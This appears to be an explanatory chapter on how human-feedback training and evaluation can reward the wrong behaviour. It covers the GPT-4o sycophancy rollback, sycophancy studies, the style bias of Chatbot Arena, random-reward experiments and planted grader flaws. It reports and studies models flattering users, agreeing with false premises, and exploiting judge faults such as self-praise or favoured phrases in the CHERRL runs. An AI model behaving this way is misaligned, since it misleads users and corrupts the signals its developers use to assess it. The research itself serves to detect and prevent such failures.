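The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study earned more for spotting wrong answers. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes have no such incentive, and can rate an answer highly just because they like it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' ratings. A sample of ChatGPT users had tried it and liked it. Within days OpenAI withdrew it for being sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have.

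### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

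OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains model updates with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

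Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model.
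- Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. Neither account reports how many users took part in the A/B test or how strongly they preferred the new model.

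### Why an A/B test can approve a worse model

An A/B test assigns users at random to the new version or the old one, which serves as the control. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if the group with the new version gives more thumbs-up, the cause is the new version and not, for example, a change in who was using ChatGPT that week. But the test measures approval, which a model can gain by flattering people.

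Consider an invented example. In 90% of conversations, the old and new versions are equally good, and users approve of 70% of the answers. In the other 10%, the user describes a bad plan. The old version objects and gets 40% approval, while the new one praises the plan and gets 80%. Overall approval is

- old version: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%,
- new version: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 80% = 71%.

With 10,000 rated answers per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the four-point gain is far too large to be due to chance. But the gain comes entirely from conversations in which the new version gave worse advice, so adding users would only make the team more confident in the wrong decision.

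A live user test is especially weak when training has already rewarded approval. OpenAI trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then counted the same kind of rating in its A/B tests. Asking different people does not help if the model has learned how to please people in general, and the same limit applies to the new contractors who judged InstructGPT.

A user rates an answer within seconds but may not discover for weeks that the advice was bad. In its first account, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

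### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI's accounts establish what the company changed, what it tested and what it failed to test, but not which change made the model sycophantic. The second account gives OpenAI's "early assessment" that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have made the model sycophantic when combined. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs reward had probably amplified the shift.

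This explanation is plausible. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken user lowers an answer's primary reward by one point, and three changes to the rewards each add 0.4 points for agreeing. The net effect of agreeing is −0.6 with any one change and −0.2 with any two, so the policy still does better by disagreeing. With all three it is +0.2, and training starts to favour agreement, which testing each change separately would not have shown.

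The direct test is an ablation that retrains the model with every change except the thumbs reward. A second run with only the thumbs reward would show whether that reward is harmful without the other changes. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so it may already have had some of these models and could have evaluated them for sycophancy. Neither account reports such a comparison.

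ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) make a broad effect more plausible. The team, at Meta, gave 14 models messages that invited unwarranted agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user. With no change to the training or the message, the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. An offline evaluation that leaves out users' profiles could therefore underestimate how sycophantic a model will be in use. However, the profiles were synthetic, and the experiment did not reproduce ChatGPT's memory.

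After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B results looked good, and to giving more weight to expert testers. These steps address the fault in the original test because they do not depend on users' approval. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could comment before a launch. That should produce more detailed feedback, but the volunteers may like flattery as much as other users do.

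### Preference data and reward models

Before the GPT-4o update, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already linked human feedback to sycophancy. The study examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a logistic regression used the results to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

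The researchers then tested a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, it scored an answer that endorsed the user's mistake and one that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the endorsements, because the corrections gave no explanation, while the researchers had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

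To see how much these errors mattered, Sharma and colleagues had a sycophantic model write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, then used the reward model to select the best one (best-of-n sampling). About 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect scorer that always chose a truthful answer if there was one. The reward model's mistakes therefore accounted for about 50 percentage points, and in the remaining cases there was no truthful answer to choose. Selection with the reward model still made answers less sycophantic than no selection. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the training of Claude 2, but they were present before reinforcement learning began.

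The 2023 regression counts agreement as sycophancy even when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of choices by people in five countries. In the first two, people favoured agreement with valid factual claims by over 14 points, so part of the preference was reasonable. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3.

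Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a training experiment with good controls. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric emphasising it and another emphasising its opposite. The instructions for writing the rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric emphasising social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric.

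After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under rubrics that emphasised the chosen values and 36.9% under rubrics that emphasised their opposites, compared with 37.9% for a neutral judge. The gap went in the same direction for all 20 pairs, and its average grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end. Only the rubric differed within each pair, so the rubric caused the gap. The researchers had picked values likely to show an effect, so the result does not indicate how often an ordinary rubric would do the same. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps went the other way.

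Filtering flattery out of the training data may not prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model became sycophantic even though preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). In pairs where only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. A team therefore has to measure sycophancy in the trained model as well as in the data.

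### Experiments with live users

In 2026 several teams randomly assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots, much as an A/B test does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. But it also did some harm, leaving them 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

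However, the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). People may simply have disliked being condemned. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with three system prompts and with none. The "objective" prompt told the model to put accuracy above agreement but stay respectful. The "soft" prompt asked for some sycophancy, and the "hard" prompt asked for more. Two hundred people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the four versions. Separately, the researchers measured accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The ratings in the table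 are adjusted differences from the objective version, on five-point scales.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| No added prompt | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft sycophancy | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard sycophancy | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version would have lost an A/B test on satisfaction. The test would also have shown no significant difference between the model without an added prompt and the hard-sycophantic one, although their accuracy under pressure differed by 51 points. A standard offline evaluation would not have revealed the problem either, because all four versions scored between 53% and 54% on ordinary test questions, where no user was pushing for an answer.

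Naveed and Fain cannot say whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or its tone, because the prompts changed both. Ratings and accuracy also came from different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a wrong answer over a right one. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the four versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions.

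The extra flattery did not increase approval in this study, perhaps because the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic. On questions with two possible answers, it agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. If extra flattery also did not increase approval of GPT-4o, the model's success in the A/B test may have come from some other part of the update, and the flattery may simply not have reduced it.

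People who can compare chatbots directly seem to favour the flattering one. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer could therefore learn more by asking users separately whether they felt understood and whether the advice was useful, though users can be wrong about usefulness too.

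### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard based on votes has the same weakness as a private A/B test. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the Arena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

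LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, included the model's Arena score of 1417 but did call it an "experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models.

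The drop from second to 32nd suggests that tuning a model for voters can greatly improve its rank. But comparing the two versions is not a controlled experiment, because Meta did not publish how their training differed. The experimental model may also have been better in ways that voters were right to reward.

### How the Arena adjusts for style

The Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, fitted to votes between pairs of models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added features of the answers' style to the regression:

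log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

Here β is a model's strength after the adjustment. The four z terms compare the answers' length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. Before rescaling, each z is

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B).

For answers of 520 and 500 tokens this is about 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33, so the same 20-token difference counts for much more between short answers. The length-controlled win rates described earlier use a similar regression, but this one applies to human votes and also covers formatting.

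Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer that is one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the regression attributed part of the effect of length to them. With all four features included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

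In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone, and the experimental Maverick dropped in rank. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But in the regression, tone had a much smaller effect than length, so much of this advantage probably came from longer answers or better models. The coefficient for emojis was almost zero, so they probably contributed little to Maverick's rank, even though they were the most conspicuous feature of its answers.

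LMArena and LMSYS acknowledge that both adjustments are observational. Like the earlier corrections for length, they can therefore remove the benefit of useful detail. A randomised experiment could avoid this by showing voters the same content with and without the extra formatting.

The regression also corrects only for the features it includes, and agreement with the user is not one of them. A flattering model would therefore keep most of its advantage, losing only the part that came from a cheerful tone. Adding agreement as a feature would also penalise models for agreeing with users who are right. The feature would have to count only unwarranted agreement, which requires judging whether each user's claim is true.

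## Training on random rewards

None of the experiments described so far included a placebo arm, a training run that matches the main run except that its reward carries no information about quality. The best-known example comes from RLVR rather than RLHF, on mathematics problems where a program normally checks the final answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer checker with a coin toss. The model's accuracy on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers earned the reward.

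### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which it solved 49.4% before training. In every run, each answer received a reward of 1 or 0, and the runs differed in the rule for giving a 1.

| Reward | Answers that earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
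|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that match the most common of 64 answers from the starting model | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | Those that match the most common answer, using only problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | A random half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

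Only the random reward is a placebo, because it carries no information about the model's answer. The majority answer is often right, and the format reward trains the model to mark its final answer clearly. Even the wrong labels may carry some information, because many are close to the right answer and the model has to give a readable answer to match them.

Shao and colleagues also varied the probability that an answer would earn the random reward. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points at probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1%, though at different speeds. When the probability was zero, all answers earned the same reward and the model did not change, as expected from the algorithm's formula.

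The ranking of the rewards depends on when training stops. At step 150 the format reward had raised accuracy by 22.0 points and the coin toss by 15.6, but by step 300 the coin toss was ahead. A team comparing arms should therefore choose the stopping point in advance.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama 3 models gained little from the coin toss or the wrong labels, and some got worse. This matters because many researchers had tested new training methods only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two such methods on ten models and found large gains on Qwen models but often none on the others.

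### A shift towards answers in code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. During training with rewards decided by coin toss, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%.

Most of the improvement came from this switch. By step 150 of the coin-toss run, accuracy had risen from 23.9% to 69.0% on problems where the model switched from words to code. On problems where it used code both before and after, accuracy had fallen from 61.2% to 57.8%.

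A correlation like this does not show that code caused the gain, so the researchers also made the model use code without any training, by forcing each answer to begin "Let's solve this using Python." That alone raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. More code therefore helps only a model that is already good at reasoning in code, which may be one reason training on random rewards worked for some models and not others.

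Code use does not fully explain the gains. When answers earned the reward only if they also avoided Python, the format reward stopped working, but the wrong labels still produced as large a gain on MATH-500 as before. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also strengthened other useful behaviors, such as not repeating text.

### How clipping can favour familiar answers

Most of the model's answers are right, so most of the answers that win the coin toss are right, and so are most of those that lose. GRPO makes the winning answers more likely and the losing ones less likely, so the high share of right answers doesn't by itself explain the improvement. The algorithm's steps show why the two effects might not cancel completely.

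1. The policy writes a group of answers to one problem, for example 16, and each earns 1 or 0.
2. GRPO computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers earn 1, the winners have an advantage of +1 and the losers −1.
3. Training makes every token in the winners more probable and every token in the losers less probable. It often takes several such updates on the same batch of answers.
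4. A clipping rule limits the change, typically to 20%. Once a token's probability is more than 20% above its value at the start of the batch, winning answers no longer push it up. Once it is more than 20% below, losing answers no longer push it down.

When the reward is a coin toss, steps 1 to 3 push each token's probability up as often as down. Clipping upsets this balance because once the probability passes its upper or lower limit, it receives only pushes back toward that limit.

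*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach, and its lower limit is 0.68, which it can. Clipping can therefore help the token's probability recover after a fall but never hold back a rise. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and can reach both. Clipping thus favours tokens that are already very probable, which would reinforce Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing code.

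Experiments on clipping have conflicting results. Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three different ways and found no reliable gain over 650 steps; some runs improved and others got worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with similar settings. In their runs, accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it, so clipping cannot be necessary for a gain.

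Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too weak to matter. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less decisive than it looks, because when rewards are assigned by coin toss, the ordinary signal changes direction each time and averages zero, while a small bias in a constant direction can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

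Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on the same model. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which don't use clipping. It changed considerably under GRPO and PPO, and with GRPO it rose with one random seed and fell with another. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two options with the same average reward, and it drifted towards whichever option was more probable at the start. Clipping or a related feature of GRPO and PPO can therefore create a bias by itself, but a large gain in a single run may also be largely due to luck.

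### Test problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems in its original training data and the random rewards helped it recall the answers. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a benchmark released after the model, Qwen reproduced none of the problems exactly and correctly answered only 2.0%.

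This is strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500, but not that recall produced the gain. To test whether it did, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards brought small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these gains faded on the 10-step problems.

However, the arithmetic problems also require long decimal calculations and no choice of method, unlike MATH-500, so a habit such as outlining a solution in code might help less. The contest results from Shao and colleagues are a closer comparison. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and all other rewards except the majority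 vote produced at most a small gain. That pattern fits recall, but each contest has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises accuracy by 3.3 points.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model's internals and attributed the gains to particular layers that trigger memorised answers. But it counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That definition would also include any question the model had learned to solve by reasoning.

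### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards mainly help models that already solve most of the training problems. They tested a version of Llama trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, 100 steps of random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 65.6% to 76.6%, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did not gain as much.

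The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. On past AIME problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated, while the stronger Llama and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved early in training. *Mirage or Method?* also found that such surprising results depend on how well the model already fits the task, measured by whether at least one of several attempts succeeds.

These results make it unlikely that the effect is specific to Qwen. They do not rule out recall, because both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

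Their mathematical explanation is also incomplete. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct. With a correct reward, the total reward of the correct answers, measured relative to the group's average, is

n(G − n)/G.

With n = 12 correct answers out of G = 16, this amount is 3. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of it is lost when a coin toss decides each reward. The average loss is also n(G − n)/G, the full amount, so the formula predicts no average push towards correct answers, however strong the model. The variance of the loss, n(G − n)/(4G), is largest when half the answers are correct, which helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models.

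### A low starting score

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a simpler objection after reviewing seven popular studies of reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most of the studies reported much lower starting scores than other evaluations of the same models. Better prompts, recommended sampling settings or more reliable ways of extracting the final answer could have produced much of the improvement without any training.

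Results from the original team support this. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that prompting the untrained model with meaningless placeholder text raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training on coin-toss rewards did. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the model scored much higher before training without the usual chat template, and that training largely brought its score with the template up to that level.

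Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not evaluate the trained models. A better evaluation might also have raised the trained models' scores. The direct test is to run every model, before and after training, with several prompts, including the one that works best for the untrained model.

### What the placebo gain means

A gain under a placebo reward can be a real gain in accuracy. With the prompt that Shao and colleagues used, the model went from answering 49% of the problems correctly to about 71%. But the reward was random and did not depend on the answer key, so information in the reward cannot have caused the improvement.

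The effect of the reward's information is the difference between the two arms. On MATH-500 that is

29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points.

Without the random-reward arm, a reader would have credited the answer checker with the full 29.1-point gain. The difference between the arms also holds up, at least in part, against the objection about low starting scores. Both arms began with the same model and prompt, so any gain that comes only from adapting to the prompt appears in both.

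The 7.7-point difference is uncertain. With 500 problems, its standard error is about 2.7 points if the two scores are independent, and that figure excludes the variation between training runs that Oertell and colleagues observed. A reliable estimate would need several runs of each arm.

The 7.7 points also don't measure everything the correct reward taught. In the correct-reward run, the share of answers in code rose at first but then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words, which did not happen with the coin toss. The two policies had partly learned different things, and the gap between them could be larger on new problems. Shao and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2026 revision that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". That claim is about the model's general ability, and a higher MATH-500 score alone cannot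 confirm or refute it.

### Two OLMo checkpoints with identical training

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the starting model matters when the training data and rewards are the same. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pre-training and one from after 5 billion tokens of "mid-training", a later stage with more carefully selected data.

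Each checkpoint answered newly generated school mathematics problems, and the researchers assigned random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, 16 times for each combination of checkpoint and set. Within each set, both checkpoints received the same answers and rewards.

| Who wrote the answers | Learner | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run's final accuracy |
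|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets, although the answers were identical. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for the coin flip to reward, therefore cannot account for the difference. Something about the later checkpoint itself made it respond more to the same training. The model could not have memorised the problems, because they were new.

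The evidence is much stronger for the later checkpoint's answers than for the earlier one's. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, the 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, but 4.2 of those points came from the run that reached 80.0%, which gained 66.5. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. Picking out the best run is also misleading in a placebo experiment, because finding it requires the answer key.

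The gains were just as erratic in ordinary training, where each checkpoint learned from its own answers. Across twelve checkpoints from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. A team therefore needs to run the random-reward placebo on its own starting model, since a result from even a slightly earlier version may not apply.

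Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could therefore improve without seeing any real problems during this training. Mao and colleagues accept that it may have learned only to apply a suitable style of solution more consistently.

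### A yoked control

Coin-toss rewards differ from correct-answer rewards in frequency as well as information. As a policy improves, more of its answers earn the correct-answer reward, but a fair coin still rewards about half of them. A yoked control removes the difference in frequency by giving one model the rewards that another model earned, regardless of its own answers.

The design comes from a classic animal experiment in which one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while a second dog received the same shocks whatever it did. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied the idea to two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In each round of a game, both copies chose A or B twice. One copy earned a reward 90% of the time for "B, then A" and 10% of the time for anything else. The other (yoked) copy received the same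 reward as the first in each round, whatever it had answered.

Across eight pairs, the copies that controlled their rewards chose "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, and the yoked copies did so in 634. Schulz then taught every copy a new version of the game. The copies that had controlled their rewards improved by 4.0 points more than the yoked copies during the test (95% interval 2.8 to 5.2). In a further comparison, the yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had received no rewards, so the uninformative rewards had done little harm.

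The two copies in this experiment had practised different answers, which could explain part of the advantage. Schulz therefore ran another experiment in which both copies trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. For one copy the rewards always followed "B, then A", and for the other they came in random rounds. The copy with informative rewards again learned a new task faster, by 8.7 points on average, and did so in all 16 pairs. Only the link between answers and rewards differed, so that link must have caused the advantage.

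The models were small and played a very simple game, and Schulz measured how quickly they learned a later task, not the quality of their answers. The experiment's design is therefore more useful than its result for testing reward hacking.

### Placebo rewards in RLHF

No published experiment appears to have run a placebo arm with a learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues' length formula is not a placebo, because it carries information about length and the policy learned to follow it. The closest match is a control in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), which trained models on their own answers to problems. The control used direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model, and randomly marked one of two correct answers to each problem as preferred.

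A placebo gain is plausible in RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues used PPO, which has the same kind of clipping rule as GRPO, and Oertell and colleagues found that PPO changed a model's accuracy under random rewards. An RLHF policy also starts with traits that people may like, such as a clear layout, and training could strengthen them whatever the reward.

Other features suggest that the gain would be smaller:

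- RLHF starts from an SFT model, which has already learned to follow instructions and use the expected format. Wu and colleagues found only marginal gains when they started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.
- RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which Chen and colleagues set to zero, following the settings of *Spurious Rewards*.

The size of the gain seen in mathematics therefore cannot be assumed for RLHF, but the reason for running a placebo still applies. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends placebo runs as a diagnostic control for reinforcement learning on language models.

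A reward model's scores can take any value, so shuffled real scores make a better placebo than coin tosses. For its own experiment, *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* suggests calculating the real scores and then shuffling them among comparable answers to the same prompt. In RLHF, if four answers scored 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.5, the placebo run would assign the same four scores in random order. This keeps the average and spread of the scores and removes only their connection to the answers. The KL penalty should remain unshuffled so that it restrains both policies equally.

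A team could also shuffle the scores for only some of the prompts. Schulz proposes this for real training runs, with a growing share of random rewards, to see whether later learning slows down. Measuring answer quality at each share would show how much the policy depends on the reward model's information and whether a little of it is enough.

Like any control arm, the placebo needs an independent measure of quality, because a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors and beat the placebo without giving better answers. If specialists consistently rate the main policy's answers below the placebo policy's, training on the reward model's scores has made the answers worse, and extra training alone cannot explain the difference.

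## Grader flaws planted on purpose

A placebo reward shows how much a policy improves when its reward carries no information, but not which faults of a real reward a policy exploits. A reward model or LLM judge has many faults, and its developers know only some of them. Several teams have therefore built rewards with a single fault they chose. They train one policy on the reward with the fault and another on the reward without it, so they know what the exploit looks like and can measure how far it spreads and how much harm it does.

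### Two judges in CHERRL

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment of this kind called CHERRL. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, judges every answer twice. In one role it scores the answer's quality against a rubric, from 0 to 1. In the other it checks for one chosen feature and outputs 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The policy's reward is

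proxy reward = quality score + 0.5 × feature score.

Suppose the feature is self-praise, which adds 0.5 to the reward. An answer with a quality score of 0.9 and no self-praise gets 0.9, while an answer with a quality score of 0.5 that praises itself gets 1.0. The better answer would get 1.4 if it also praised itself, so the policy can collect the bonus without giving up quality, and any drop in quality comes from how the policy learns.

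The researchers planted four features:

- Lexical: certain favoured words, such as "empower" or the closing phrase "feel free".
- Tone: blessings and other warm closing remarks.
- Self-praise: a statement that the answer is good or meets all the requirements.
- Format: a rigid structure with three parts.

They planted each feature in two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which contains health questions. This gave eight runs, all training Qwen3-4B with GRPO. A control run on each dataset used only the quality score.

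Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where the proxy reward kept climbing while the quality score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench.

### Dating the onset of hacking

Because CHERRL records the two scores separately, Wang and colleagues could date the start of hacking with a fixed rule instead of judging by eye. The rule combines two measurements at each training step, both averaged over five neighbouring steps:

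- The gap is the average proxy reward minus the average quality score. By the formula above, it equals half the share of answers in which the judge found the feature.
- The spread is the percentage of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut, according to text-matching rules. An answer counts as top-scoring if its proxy reward is at least 0.99.

For a gap threshold g and a spread threshold s, the onset is

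the first step t at which gap(t) ≥ g and spread(t) ≥ s.

The researchers used three values of g (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four of s (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). A gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers contain the feature. Each of the twelve combinations gives an onset date. The researchers used the most common date as the official onset and the earliest and latest dates as the range.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
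|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
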